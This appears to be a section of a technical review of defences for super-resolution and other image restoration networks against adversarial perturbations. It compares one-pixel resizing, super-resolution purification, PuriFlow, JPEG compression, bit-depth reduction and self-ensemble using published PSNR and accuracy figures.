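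Bicubic interpolation lies between the two. At the centre of the row, it also erases the finest pattern, because the weights on either side are equal and the alternating values cancel. But it preserves somewhat coarser patterns better than linear interpolation does. In the common version described earlier, the pattern +8, +8, −8, −8 keeps 78% of its strength at the centre, compared with 50% under linear interpolation. Real texture of the same coarseness is preserved equally well, so bicubic interpolation should reduce the quality lost on clean images but leave more of the perturbation.

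Anti-aliasing matters when the shrink factor is larger. Suppose a program halves a row by keeping every second pixel. The fine perturbation +8, −8, +8, −8 becomes +8, +8, and after enlargement the whole row is 8 levels too bright. This effect, in which a fine pattern becomes a false coarse one, is called aliasing, and here it leaves the perturbation at full strength. An anti-aliasing filter prevents this by averaging neighbouring pixels before any are discarded, over an area that grows with the shrink factor. Ordinary linear interpolation does not widen the area in this way. When it shrinks a row to a third of its length, each new pixel typically falls exactly on an old one, so the program reads one pixel in three and ignores the rest. For a one-pixel resize, the filter would be hardly wider than normal, so switching it on makes almost no difference.

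*Beware of Aliases* (2024) provides some evidence that resampling affects robustness. It compares ways of shrinking and enlarging the internal features of Restormer when the network is used for denoising. One alternative to Restormer's own method raised the PSNR under a 20-step attack from 25.0 to 26.7 dB, while the PSNR on unattacked images fell only from 40.02 to 39.88 dB. This method changes the network rather than adding a defence in front of it, but the result is the expected trade-off of slightly less detail for somewhat more robustness.

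The enlargement step can also be a trained super-resolution network instead of a fixed formula, in which case $R$ is no longer linear and the calculations above do not apply.

### The one-pixel resize on EDSR

In 2019, Choi and colleagues tested the one-pixel resize on the full version of EDSR. They attacked the network with I-FGSM at a budget of 8, shrank the attacked input by one pixel, restored its size and fed it to the network. The resize raised the PSNR between the network's output and the clean output from 16.14 to 25.01 dB. The typical error fell from about 40 brightness levels to about 14.

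This is a large improvement for an operation that takes so little compute, but the output was still well below 30 dB and visibly damaged. The defence helped EDSR about as much as forcing the attacker to compute the perturbation on CARN instead, which had left EDSR at 24.12 dB.

The measured gain of 8.9 dB is plausible given the derivation above. If the output error shrank in proportion to the perturbation, a one-pixel linear resize would gain about 5.5 dB against a random pattern and 14 dB against a chessboard, and the measured gain lies between the two. This is only a rough check, because Choi and colleagues did not report which interpolation they used, and because the output error does not grow in proportion to the perturbation. For example, Huang and colleagues tested the newer network LIIF at fourfold enlargement and measured 16.6 dB with a budget of 8, 20.4 dB with a budget of 4 and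 27.1 dB with a budget of 2. The first halving of the budget thus gained less than 4 dB, and the second gained nearly 7 dB. By that comparison, the resize helped EDSR about as much as cutting the attacker's budget to between a half and a quarter would help LIIF.

Resizing also helps because super-resolution networks are especially sensitive to high-frequency patterns, which change quickly from pixel to pixel and are the ones resizing removes best. In a 2021 study, Choi and colleagues restricted the attacker to part of the frequency range. At each step they converted the perturbation into frequencies, kept only the lowest or highest quarter in each direction, and converted it back. Super-resolution networks were more vulnerable to the high-frequency attack. The low-frequency attack could also damage EDSR's output, but only with a perturbation large enough to be visible in the input. The deblurring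 network DeepDeblur was more vulnerable to the low-frequency attack, so the benefit of resizing for super-resolution may not carry over to other tasks.

### The cost on unattacked images

A defence has to process every image, because the system cannot detect which ones contain a perturbation. In their 2020 follow-up, Choi and colleagues applied random resizing to unattacked inputs and compared EDSR's outputs with the ground truth. PSNR fell from 27.54 to 26.32 dB, so the mean squared error rose by about a third. They considered this loss significant and gave it as a reason to change the network's training instead of its input.

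Subtracting the 1.2 dB loss from the 8.9 dB gain does not give a valid net benefit of 7.7 dB for resizing, for the reason shown in the table.

| | 2019 test | 2020 test |
|---|---|---|
| Network | EDSR, full version | EDSR, smaller baseline version |
| Input | attacked, budget 8 | unattacked |
| Resize | one pixel smaller, then restored | random |
| Output compared with | clean output | ground truth |
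| PSNR without the defence | 16.14 dB | 27.54 dB |
| PSNR with the defence | 25.01 dB | 26.32 dB |
| Typical error, without and with | 40 and 14 levels | 10.7 and 12.3 levels |

Subtracting the 1.2 dB loss on clean images from the 8.9 dB gain would be misleading, because the two figures come from different networks and resizing methods. Even with the same network and resizing method, the subtraction would count part of the loss twice. The reference is the clean output from the image before resizing, so the 25.01 dB already includes the error from any real texture the defence erases. Decibels also express ratios, and these two apply to errors of different sizes. The gain divides a large squared error by almost eight, while the loss adds about a third to a much smaller one.

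A fair comparison would use the same network, resizing method and images, and compare with the ground truth the network's outputs for the clean image $x$, the attacked image $x+d$, and their resized versions $Rx$ and $R(x+d)$. The operator of a real system could then weigh the loss on ordinary images against the gain on attacked ones, given how often attacks are likely to occur.

The 2021 study by Choi and colleagues comes closer to this because it measured both the protection random resizing gives and the loss of quality it causes on the same networks. They measured protection with a vulnerability index, the PSNR of the attacked input divided by the PSNR of the resulting output. A higher value means greater vulnerability; for EDSR on Set5, the figures given earlier yield 41.37 / 17.05, or 2.4. The defences they tried, including random resizing, generally lowered the index but left it above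 1, so the attack still harmed the output more than the input. Random resizing also lowered the quality of unattacked outputs, and the attack's damage was still clearly visible in the example images from EDSR. The researchers published these results as charts rather than exact figures, and the index again uses the clean output as its reference, so the results do not establish how much quality a resize saves overall.

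### What randomness adds

Random resizing comes from research on classifiers. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed resizing a picture of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size between 299 and 330, then placing it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels and filling the rest with black. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. Unlike the shrink-and-restore operation that it inspired, this defence never makes the picture smaller and does not restore its original size.

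The defence reduced classifiers' accuracy only slightly. On 5,000 images that all four tested classifiers had labelled correctly, accuracy with the defence was between 97.3% and 99.3%. Small changes in an image seldom change its label, but they always change a restoration network's output.

The next table gives the accuracy of one of these classifiers, Inception-v3, under three attacks. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack refine the perturbation over many steps, while the fast gradient sign attack in the last column takes a single step with a budget of 2. With no defence, the accuracy was 0% under the first two attacks and 33% under the third.

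| Defence | What the attacker computed the perturbation for | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed enlargement from 330 to 331 pixels | the network at 330 pixels | 97.8% | 99.4% | 56.2% |
| Random size and position | the network alone | 96.9% | 98.3% | 65.1% |
| Random size and position | one fixed size and position | 97.4% | 98.2% | 63.8% |
| Random size and position | 21 sizes and positions together | 62.9% | 81.3% | 41.2% |

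Against an attacker who does not account for the defence, a fixed enlargement by one pixel worked about as well as the random version under both iterative attacks. Randomness helps mainly against an adaptive attacker, who can account for a fixed resize exactly but has to guess which of many random ones the system will use. This advantage is limited, since a perturbation computed for only 21 of the 12,528 combinations did much more harm (last row).

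Xie and colleagues also tested the effect of position separately from size by moving the picture a single pixel without resizing it, which left the pixel values unchanged. The attacker had prepared for three of the four possible positions, and the system used the fourth. Inception-v3 labelled 97% of the images correctly under DeepFool and 70% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. For these attacks, misalignment can therefore disrupt a perturbation without any blurring. Random changes of brightness, contrast, hue or saturation helped much less than resizing and padding.

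This effect of position should matter less for super-resolution. Classifiers repeatedly merge neighbouring features, so moving the picture by one pixel changes which features merge. Choi and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that restoration networks usually avoid such merging to preserve detail. EDSR consists of convolutional layers that treat every position alike. If the whole input moves by one pixel, the output moves by four, except near the borders, and the perturbation does the same damage as before. Padding would therefore do little for EDSR. The one-pixel resize does not depend on misalignment either, because restoring the size moves everything back into place, as shown by the equal weights of the left and right neighbours in the formula derived above. With linear interpolation, the resize helps because it blurs the input.

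Random resizing would also produce a slightly different restored picture from the same input on each run, because the pattern of blur changes. Such variation usually doesn't change a classifier's label, but it could appear as flicker in a restored video.

### Larger shrink factors and newer networks

There appear to be no published tests of larger shrink factors as a defence for restoration networks, or of the one-pixel resize on networks introduced since the 2021 study. Mohus and Li describe only one pre-processing defence for super-resolution in their review, the 2019 one-pixel test. Huang and colleagues did not test resizing as a defence for the newer networks they attacked, but they did try DIM, an attack developed for classifiers that randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. It barely affected LIIF at fourfold enlargement, leaving the output at 33.1 dB, compared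 with 16.6 dB under their own attack. A perturbation that works at many sizes may be harder to find, or a method designed for classifiers may just suit super-resolution badly.

The best recent measurements of larger factors concern image editors, programs that alter a photo according to a written instruction. Some people add a perturbation to their own photos to make such edits fail, but editors shrink large photos before processing them, which weakens this protection. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives how much of a perturbation remains. An ideal anti-aliased reduction by a factor $r$ removes every pattern too fine for the smaller image and keeps the rest, which in two dimensions is $1/r^2$ of all possible patterns. If the perturbation contains all patterns equally, as random noise does, its mean square falls to $1/r^2$ of its original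 value and its typical size to $1/r$. A perturbation of 8 levels would shrink to 4 levels when the image's width and height are halved, and to 2 levels when they are quartered. Guo and colleagues argue that perturbations built from signed gradient steps, as in I-FGSM, are close to this kind of noise.

In one set of measurements, shrinking a photo divided the perturbation's effect by roughly the shrink factor. The perturbation was computed at the full size of two-megapixel photos, and its effect on the edited picture was scored with LPIPS, a trained measure of visible difference in which 0 means no difference. The score was 0.157 without shrinking, 0.077 at a factor of two and 0.044 at a factor of three. Dividing 0.157 by two and by three gives 0.079 and 0.052.

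Coarser perturbations lasted longer, as the four-pixel example suggests. When the researchers used a method called Mist to compute a perturbation on a one-megapixel copy and enlarged it to fit a photo of typically 11 megapixels, the score was 0.222 after shrinking the photo by a factor of two and still 0.097 after shrinking it by a factor of eight. Perturbations designed to survive resizing did even better. In a comparison of three common anti-aliased filters, the choice of filter made hardly any difference to perturbations of this kind. The editors did not enlarge the photos again, but ordinary interpolation could not have restored the patterns that shrinking had removed.

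It is unclear how much of this would carry over to super-resolution. The editor that Guo and colleagues examined most closely responded mainly to coarse patterns, whereas super-resolution networks are more sensitive to fine ones, so shrinking the input further might protect them better than it protects an editor. It would also reduce image quality more, because the inputs are already small. If an input is halved, restored to its original size and then enlarged fourfold, the network has no more information than if it enlarged the halved image eightfold. Huang and colleagues report that LIIF scores 27.60 dB on unattacked images at fourfold enlargement and 24.79 dB at eightfold. Halving the input would therefore lower scores on unattacked images by roughly 2.8 dB, more than twice the loss measured for random resizing in 2020.

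## Can a super-resolution network clean the input of another network?

Researchers built the defences in this section for classifiers, which only have to label an image correctly. A super-resolution network enlarges the attacked image and fills in new detail before the classifier labels it. This can restore most of the lost accuracy if the attacker does not know about the defence. But the enlarged image can be labelled correctly and still differ a lot from the original, and a restoration network would carry those differences into its output.

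### Moving an image back towards natural images

A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels consists of 268,203 numbers. Almost every combination of these numbers looks like random noise. Pictures of real scenes make up only a tiny part, which researchers call the manifold of natural images. In *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) assume that a perturbation pushes an image slightly off this manifold. A super-resolution network learns from natural images to produce natural images, so its output for the attacked image should lie close to the manifold again.

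This argument depends on three assumptions. The perturbation must point away from natural images, because nothing in the network's training would make it remove a pattern that looks like real texture. The network must also map attacked images to natural images with the same content, although it was not trained on any attacked images. Finally, the perturbation must not exploit the super-resolution network itself. EDSR turns some faint perturbations into large errors, so it does not move every input back towards natural images. A perturbation computed for a classifier is less likely to cause such errors.

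To test the idea, Mustafa and colleagues trained a detector on 10,000 pairs of clean and attacked images. It told the two apart with 99.6% accuracy, and after super-resolution it labelled about 91% of the attacked images as clean. This fits the manifold explanation but does not prove it, because enlarging an image may just disturb the traces the detector had learned to recognise.

### Wavelet denoising followed by EDSR

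The defence of Mustafa and colleagues first removes some noise with a wavelet transform, which describes an image by coefficients for details of different sizes and directions. In photographs, a few coefficients are large and most are close to zero, so the small ones are mostly noise. The defence replaces each coefficient $w$ by

$$D(w)=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{t}{|w|}\right)w .$$

With a threshold $t$ of 4, a coefficient of 10 shrinks to 6 and a coefficient of −3 becomes 0. Each group of coefficients has its own threshold, equal to the variance of the noise divided by the standard deviation of the image detail in that group. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4, the threshold is 1 for detail with a standard deviation of 16, and 8 for detail with a standard deviation of 2. Thresholding therefore preserves most of the strong texture but removes most of the faint texture along with the noise.

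EDSR then doubles the image's width and height, and the classifier receives the enlarged image without any shrinking. The researchers tested 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, choosing only images that the undefended classifier labelled correctly. They computed all perturbations for the classifier alone, with a budget of 10 for the single-step attack and at most 16 for the iterative ones. The table gives the accuracy of the classifier Inception-v3. The last attack is a version of DIM, the attack with random resizing.

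| Defence | No attack | Single step | I-FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | DIM with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30.5% | 11.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Wavelet denoising | 94.0% | 32.7% | 76.4% | 76.3% | 5.8% |
| EDSR | 96.2% | 73.3% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 27.1% |
| Both | 97.0% | 79.7% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 31.7% |

EDSR provides most of the protection, and the combination almost completely undoes I-FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The combination is much less effective against DIM, whose perturbations have to work at many image sizes. This suggests that the resizing itself is an important part of the protection.

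A comparison with plain interpolation supports this. On another set of 1,000 images, the researchers enlarged the attacked image by copying each pixel into a block of two by two. Copying removes nothing from the perturbation, yet it raised accuracy under I-FGSM from 10.1% to 86.4%, compared with 89.7% for EDSR. Accuracy on unattacked images was higher with copying (94.9%) than with EDSR (90.4%). EDSR was clearly better only against harder attacks, such as the single-step attack with a budget of 10 (69.8% against 52.9% for copying). Halving the image and restoring its size with linear interpolation gave only 40.6% under I-FGSM.

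One result casts doubt on the exact figures. Copying each pixel into a block and then shrinking the image again should return the original pixels, but accuracy under I-FGSM still rose from 10.1% to 45.9%. Rounding may explain part of the rise, because attacks often change pixel values by fractional amounts and software rounds the results to whole numbers when it saves the image. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that this rounding, together with the usual rescaling of pixel values, made about 38% of their attacked images harmless.

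When EDSR enlarged images fourfold instead of twofold, the classifier's accuracy on unattacked images fell from 97.2% to 59.2%. At both sizes, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was almost the same as without it, so the attack accounted for little of the loss. In *RAIN*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2020) attribute the loss to the classifier, which had been trained on images of the original size.

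All these results assume a grey-box attacker. When Mustafa and colleagues let the attacker include the denoising step and EDSR when calculating the attack, accuracy under I-FGSM dropped from 90.1% to 30.7%.

### Smaller networks and random shrinking

EDSR is too large for cheap hardware, so Bhardwaj, Gope and colleagues (2021) tried much smaller networks in *Super-Efficient Super Resolution for Fast Adversarial Defense at the Edge*. Their defence compresses the image as a JPEG, applies wavelet denoising and then uses one of these networks to double the image's width and height. They attacked three classifiers with a budget of 8, again using attacks that did not take the defence into account.

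The smallest network, SESR-M2, has 10,600 parameters, about 4,000 times fewer than EDSR. Its enlarged images are less accurate (33.3 dB against 35.0 dB on a standard test set), but it protected the classifiers equally well. Under projected gradient descent, ResNet-50's accuracy was 49.7% with SESR-M2, 46.4% with EDSR, 31.5% when the image was enlarged by copying pixels, and 17.1% with no defence. For Inception-v3, all three enlargement methods gave 69% to 70%. A network that restores images more accurately therefore does not necessarily protect a classifier better.

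RAIN, a defence by Du and colleagues, shrinks the image before super-resolution. It keeps one random pixel from each 2×2 block, shifts the smaller image by a random distance of a few pixels and enlarges it with EDSR. Picking pixels without averaging can cause aliasing, so the protection comes mainly from the attacker not knowing which pixels RAIN will keep.

On STL10, a set of small photographs, random shrinking followed by bicubic enlargement reduced accuracy on unattacked images from 100% to 81.2%. Enlarging with EDSR instead gave 93.5%, because EDSR put back fine detail that the classifier relied on. The full defence also trained EDSR further to reduce the classifier's errors, so this detail only had to help the classifier label the image, not match the original.

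RAIN kept 93.3% accuracy on unattacked ImageNet images and 52.3% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Its accuracy fell to 1.2% under projected gradient descent with a budget of 8, and to zero when the attacker averaged the gradient over many random choices.

### Blurring before super-resolution

Dai and colleagues deliberately blur the image before it enters the super-resolution network. For ImageNet, their filter replaces each pixel with the unweighted average of the 14 other pixels in the surrounding three-by-five block. This shrinks a chessboard perturbation of 8 levels to about 1.1 levels and a random pattern of 8 levels to about 2.1. The one-pixel linear resize would leave about 1.6 and 4.3, so the filter leaves about half as much of a random pattern, but it also removes more of the picture.

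ResShift, a diffusion network for super-resolution, then restores detail in 15 steps, starting from the blurred image with added noise. It was trained on pairs of degraded and sharp images. The degraded images contained blur and random noise, so they were somewhat like the filtered images. The classifier receives the result at its usual input size.

The main test on ImageNet used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a budget of 8. With the full defence, ResNet-50 labelled 75.3% of unattacked images correctly, about as many as it usually does without a defence. On attacked images, it labelled 67.6% correctly with the full defence, 55.9% with only the blur, which is a simple average, and 41.2% with only ResShift, a trained network.

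Wider filters removed more of the image but added little protection. With a five-by-five average, accuracy under attack rose slightly to 68.5%, but accuracy on unattacked images fell to 70.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten categories, the researchers used a two-by-two average, and the defence kept 92.5% accuracy on unattacked images and 82.0% under AutoAttack.

Some tests gave the attacker access to ResShift but not to the gradient of the blur filter, because the researchers' software blocked it. This weakened the attacker unnecessarily, since the filter is a fixed average and anyone who knows its weights can easily calculate its gradient. The 66.9% reported for this setting, on ImageNet with a budget of 4, may therefore understate the damage an informed attacker could do.

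### PuriFlow: super-resolution followed by diffusion

Diffusion networks can also clean a classifier's input without enlarging it. DiffPure, a widely used method from 2022, adds random noise to the attacked image and then uses a diffusion network to remove the noise. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, but it also masks part of the picture. *NADD* (2026) describes how more noise makes clean and attacked images harder to tell apart but increases the risk that the restored image shows something different from the original.

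Park, Park and colleagues, in *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion*, presented a combination called PuriFlow at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. A super-resolution network, usually ESRGAN, doubles the attacked image's width and height, and linear interpolation shrinks it back to its original size. If $x'$ is the result, PuriFlow then adds noise,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x'+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z ,$$

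where $z$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time $t$ increases from 0 to 1,000. A diffusion network removes the noise again, and the classifier labels the image.

#### The first-order argument

Park and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why the first stage should help. Let $g$ stand for enlarging an image with super-resolution and shrinking it back. For a small perturbation $d$,

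$$g(x+d)=g(x)+Jd+\text{an error of at most } C\lVert d\rVert_2^2 .$$

The matrix $J$ describes how $g$ responds to small changes of $x$, and $C$ is a constant. The proof in the supplement to *Adversarial Purification via Super-Resolution and Diffusion* makes two main assumptions. The first is that a clean image comes back nearly unchanged, so $g(x)\approx x$. The second is that $J$ keeps changes along the manifold of natural images and removes changes that point away from it. Writing $\Pi$ for this operation, a projection, gives

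$$g(x+d)\approx x+\Pi d .$$

Suppose a perturbation has a part of length 3 along the manifold and a part of length 4 perpendicular to it. Applying $g$ removes the perpendicular part, which reduces the perturbation's total length from 5 to 3. Even in this ideal case, the defence does not remove a perturbation that resembles a natural change in the image.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. If $g$ returns every natural image unchanged, it must preserve changes along the manifold, but it need not remove any others. If $g$ returned all images unchanged, including attacked ones, the whole perturbation would remain. A projection also never makes a perturbation longer, but in the 2019 tests of Choi and colleagues, ESRGAN turned changes of at most 8 levels into errors of about 85 levels. This result does not refute the assumption directly, because that version enlarged images fourfold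 and its output was not shrunk again, but it does show that ideal behaviour should not be assumed.

The argument also holds only if the error term is small. This term depends on the perturbation's total length, which grows with the number of pixels. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by 4 levels produces a perturbation with a length of about 1,550 levels.

#### What super-resolution restores

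Park and colleagues also tested which information the cleaning methods restore. They fed the original, attacked and cleaned images to VGG-19, a classifier that researchers often use to compare images, and measured how far the internal features of the attacked and cleaned images were from those of the original. Early layers respond to fine detail such as edges, and later layers to larger structures and objects. Super-resolution brought the early-layer features closer to the original than diffusion did, even when diffusion ran for longer. Using super-resolution first and diffusion second reduced the distance in all the layers shown.

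This is some evidence that the two stages complement each other. However, developers train networks like ESRGAN partly to match VGG features, so the measurement favours super-resolution. Similar VGG features also do not guarantee similar pixels.

#### Accuracy with and without super-resolution

The simplest comparison used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 100 steps of projected gradient descent and a budget of 4. The attacker knew only the classifier, and the diffusion time was 10.

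| Defence | No attack | Under attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0% | almost 0 |
| Super-resolution and shrinking | 73.7% | 30.7% | 0.01 |
| Diffusion | 74.5% | 38.4% | 1.08 |
| PuriFlow | 74.0% | 49.9% | 1.09 |

Adding super-resolution to diffusion raises accuracy by 11.5 percentage points and takes almost no extra time. In the same setting, adding more noise by increasing PuriFlow's diffusion time from 10 to 50 also raised accuracy under attack from 49.9% to 65.7%, while accuracy on unattacked images fell by only 0.3 points.

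The researchers also tested against attackers who knew the whole defence. In the next table, WRN-28-10 is a CIFAR-10 classifier. In the last row, the attacker averages gradients over the defence's random noise. Both defences in that row use a newer diffusion method that repeats a single denoising step.

| Images and classifier | Attack and budget | Diffusion: no attack / attack | With super-resolution: no attack / attack |
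|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | AutoAttack, 4 | 67.8% / 40.9% | 71.7% / 52.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | AutoAttack, 8 | 89.4% / 70.6% | 90.1% / 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | averaged gradient descent, 8 | 93.8% / 59.4% | 94.1% / 60.8% |

The gain ranges from 1.4 to 16.5 points. A gain of 1.4 points is too small to count as evidence, because the researchers measured accuracy under these attacks on only 512 images, which gives a standard error of about two points. In the ImageNet comparison, diffusion alone also ran for slightly longer (150 instead of 130), which may explain part of its lower accuracy on unattacked images.

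### Protecting a label and protecting an image

A classifier outputs the label with the highest score. If cleaning lowers the score for "zebra" from 90% to 60%, the label is still correct, so a few false or missing stripes do no harm. But a restoration network has to enlarge or sharpen the stripes themselves. If the cleaning step removes a stripe, the network has no information that it was there, and if the cleaning step adds a false one, the network will probably process it like a real stripe.

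In the PuriFlow tests, Park and colleagues enlarged and shrank attacked images up to three times in a row, without diffusion. Each round moved the images further from the originals in mean squared error, even though the classifier's errors became smaller and then levelled off. They also note that diffusion often leaves an image further from the original than the attack did.

Other recent defences make similar compromises. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their cleaned images can be relatively low in quality and recommend using them mainly to detect attacks. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) changes an attacked image until the relationships between its parts resemble those in clean images, and measures success by classification accuracy.

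*SuperPure* (Khalili, Park and colleagues, 2025) goes further and deletes pixels. It defends against adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns that an attacker can print and stick onto an object. According to the paper, super-resolution alone can leave a large patch partly intact or even sharpen it. SuperPure shrinks the image by a factor of four, enlarges it with a relative of ESRGAN and blanks out the pixels that changed most, then repeats the process. A classifier can often recognise an object despite the gaps, but a restoration network would receive an image with missing pixels.

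Errors from cleaning may still do less harm than an attack of the same size because, like the random noise in Choi and colleagues' 2021 tests, they are not aimed at the restoration network. A cleaning step could therefore improve the output for attacked images even if it made their pixels less accurate. But a cleaning network adds detail at edges and in fine texture, where super-resolution networks are most sensitive. In one example from Mustafa and colleagues, EDSR strengthened fine detail along the outline of a bird, and a sparse trace of the perturbation remained.

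Only measurements on restoration networks can show how these effects balance. Researchers have tried ESRGAN in front of networks that remove weather, but there appear to be no such tests of PuriFlow or of the blur with ResShift. The high accuracy on unattacked images in the tables above doesn't show how much pre-processing would degrade the restoration of such images, because any image that gets the right label counts as a complete success.

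### Attacks on the cleaning network

A cleaning network can also be attacked. EDSR and ESRGAN, the cleaners used here, are vulnerable to I-FGSM. An attacker who knows which one is used can compute a perturbation that makes it produce false texture. The restoration network then receives much stronger errors than the attacker could have added directly. A fixed blur or resize does not have this weakness, because its weights limit how much it can amplify a change.

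The cleaner may also be malicious from the start. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues altered networks so that their outputs looked normal but misled a classifier, so good image quality does not show that a network is safe. Reid and colleagues warn that trained pre-processing networks give attackers a stealthy way to influence whatever comes after them. The risk is practical because these defences usually rely on ready-made networks. Park and colleagues, for example, downloaded trained versions of EDSR and two other super-resolution networks from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models.

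## How does resizing compare with other defences?

In 2019, Choi and colleagues found that the one-pixel resize protected EDSR slightly better than self-ensemble, which averages several runs of the network. But self-ensemble, unlike resizing, does not blur the picture. In a later test, JPEG compression reduced attack damage more than random resizing did, but it also lowered the quality of unattacked images more. Retraining the network can lower quality less than any of these except self-ensemble, but it requires training data and computing power.

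### JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction

JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block with 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone to something close to a chessboard. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number, and the decoder multiplies it by the same step size. The steps are larger for fine patterns because people notice errors in them less. At a quality setting of 75 out of 100, a common table of steps for brightness runs from 5 for coarse patterns to about 60 for fine ones.

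In a smooth part of a picture, the fine JPEG coefficients are close to zero. A perturbation that changes each pixel by +8 or −8 at random spreads over all 64 coefficients in a block, typically changing each by about 8. With a quantisation step of 50, any coefficient smaller than 25 in magnitude rounds to zero, so JPEG removes nearly all of the fine part of the perturbation. Much of the coarse part survives because the steps there are about the same size as the perturbation's coefficients.

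JPEG removes less of a chessboard of the same strength than of the random pattern. About two thirds of the chessboard's mean square sits in a single coefficient of about 53, which JPEG rounds to 50, so roughly 6 of the 8 levels remain. The one-pixel linear resize works better on the chessboard, which it reduces to 1.6 levels, than on the random pattern, which it reduces only to 4.3.

Bit-depth reduction rounds the pixel values themselves. An ordinary image stores each value with 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. With 3 bits there are only 8 levels, about 36 apart. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* uses both 3 bits and JPEG quality 75 as standard defences for comparison (2026), and the effect on single pixels is easy to follow:

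| Original value | Attacked value | Original after rounding | Attacked after rounding | Remaining change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 108 | 109 | 109 | 0 |
| 90 | 98 | 73 | 109 | 36 |

The rounding removes the first change and makes the second more than four times larger. If pixel values are spread evenly, a change of 8 levels crosses a rounding boundary about 22% of the time. The average change therefore stays at 8 levels, but its root-mean-square size doubles to about 17. Rounding also adds an error of about 10.5 levels to an unattacked image, which lowers the input's PSNR to 27.7 dB.

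JPEG can enlarge a change in the same way. Suppose a faint texture has a coefficient of 20 and the rounding step is 50. The coefficient normally rounds to zero, but a perturbation that raises it to 28 makes it round to 50. This happens less often than with pixel values, because most coefficients for fine detail in a photograph are near zero, far from a rounding boundary. That probably explains much of JPEG's advantage as a defence.

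In January 2026, Dai and Jiang suggested applying JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction to the guide pictures that some super-resolution networks use. They argued that both methods disrupt fine patterns, but did not test them. The calculation above supports the suggestion more for JPEG than for bit-depth reduction.

Newer versions of both methods exist for other kinds of network. *Dithering Defense* (2026) rounds pixel values with Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. A flat area of 100 becomes a mixture of pixels at 109 and 73 that still averages 100. On DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network, versions of this method came first or second in 15 of 16 combinations of task and attack condition. With JPEG, classification accuracy was below 33% under the strongest attack, compared with 94.9% for the undefended network on clean images. Dithering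 looks less suitable for super-resolution because it replaces smooth tones with the kind of fine pattern that super-resolution networks amplify.

Trained compression networks are the successors of JPEG, and their decoders fill in plausible detail. *Keep It Real* (2025) finds that only networks with realistic and accurate reconstructions gave meaningful protection against strong attacks that targeted the defence as well as the model behind it. It did not test restoration, where plausible detail in the wrong place would count as an error.

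### Averaging flipped and rotated copies

Geometric self-ensemble runs the network on eight versions of the input: the image in four rotations, each with and without a mirror flip. It then reverses the rotation or flip of each output and averages the results. If $T_i$ is one of the eight operations,

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}T_i^{-1}f(T_i x).$$

"Enhanced Deep Residual Networks for Single Image Super-Resolution" (2017), which introduced EDSR, used this method to improve ordinary image quality. It also weakens an attack, because the attacker computed the perturbation for one orientation. Turning the image also turns the perturbation, so the network's weights act on it differently, and the errors in the eight outputs differ and partly cancel when averaged. If a network treated all orientations exactly alike, the eight outputs would be identical after realignment and averaging them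 would give no protection.

In the 2019 test, self-ensemble raised EDSR's PSNR from 16.14 to 23.47 dB under I-FGSM with a budget of 8. The typical error fell from about 40 brightness levels to 17, compared with 14 for the one-pixel resize. If the errors from the eight orientations had been unrelated and equal in size, averaging would have reduced the typical error to 14 levels and raised PSNR by 9.0 dB, rather than the measured 7.3. Either the errors were partly correlated, or some orientations had larger errors than others.

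Self-ensemble needs no blurring or rounding, so it discards none of the picture. However, it runs the network eight times per image, and the extra computation matters for video or for a network with 43 million parameters.

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that averages inside the network. The method shifts the image by a few whole pixels, computes the internal features for each shifted copy, moves the features back into line and averages them. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 copies. If the errors in the copies are unrelated, averaging reduces the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt{49}=7$.

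This defence was tested on several tasks that produce a value for every pixel. It reduced the error under one attack by 72% when estimating distance from a pair of cameras, and recovered up to 29% of the lost accuracy when estimating motion between video frames. In the motion task, averaging features worked better than averaging outputs. Processing 49 copies of each image added only 0.06 seconds per image for the classifier ResNet-50, because a graphics card can process them in parallel, but peak memory rose from 158 to 650 megabytes.

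Like padding, shifts would probably do little for EDSR, because its output moves with the input. Lao and colleagues also found that rotations worked on ResNet-50, and self-ensemble already uses rotations.

### Five defences on 16 networks

The broadest comparison of these methods is the 2021 study by Choi and colleagues. It covers 16 networks, including five for super-resolution, three for denoising, one for deblurring and one for colouring black-and-white pictures. The other six translate images, for example by turning horses into zebras, which is not restoration. The researchers attacked the networks with I-FGSM and compared JPEG, random resizing, bit-depth reduction, self-ensemble and adversarial training (training a network on attacked images).

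JPEG compression lowered the vulnerability index most, but it also most reduced the quality of the networks' outputs on unattacked images, measured against the ground truth. Self-ensemble preserved that quality best, followed by adversarial training. None of the five defences completely removed the attack's damage.

JPEG's two extreme results both occur because rounding removes faint texture along with the perturbation. In the example images from EDSR, every defence except self-ensemble visibly degraded the output even without an attack.

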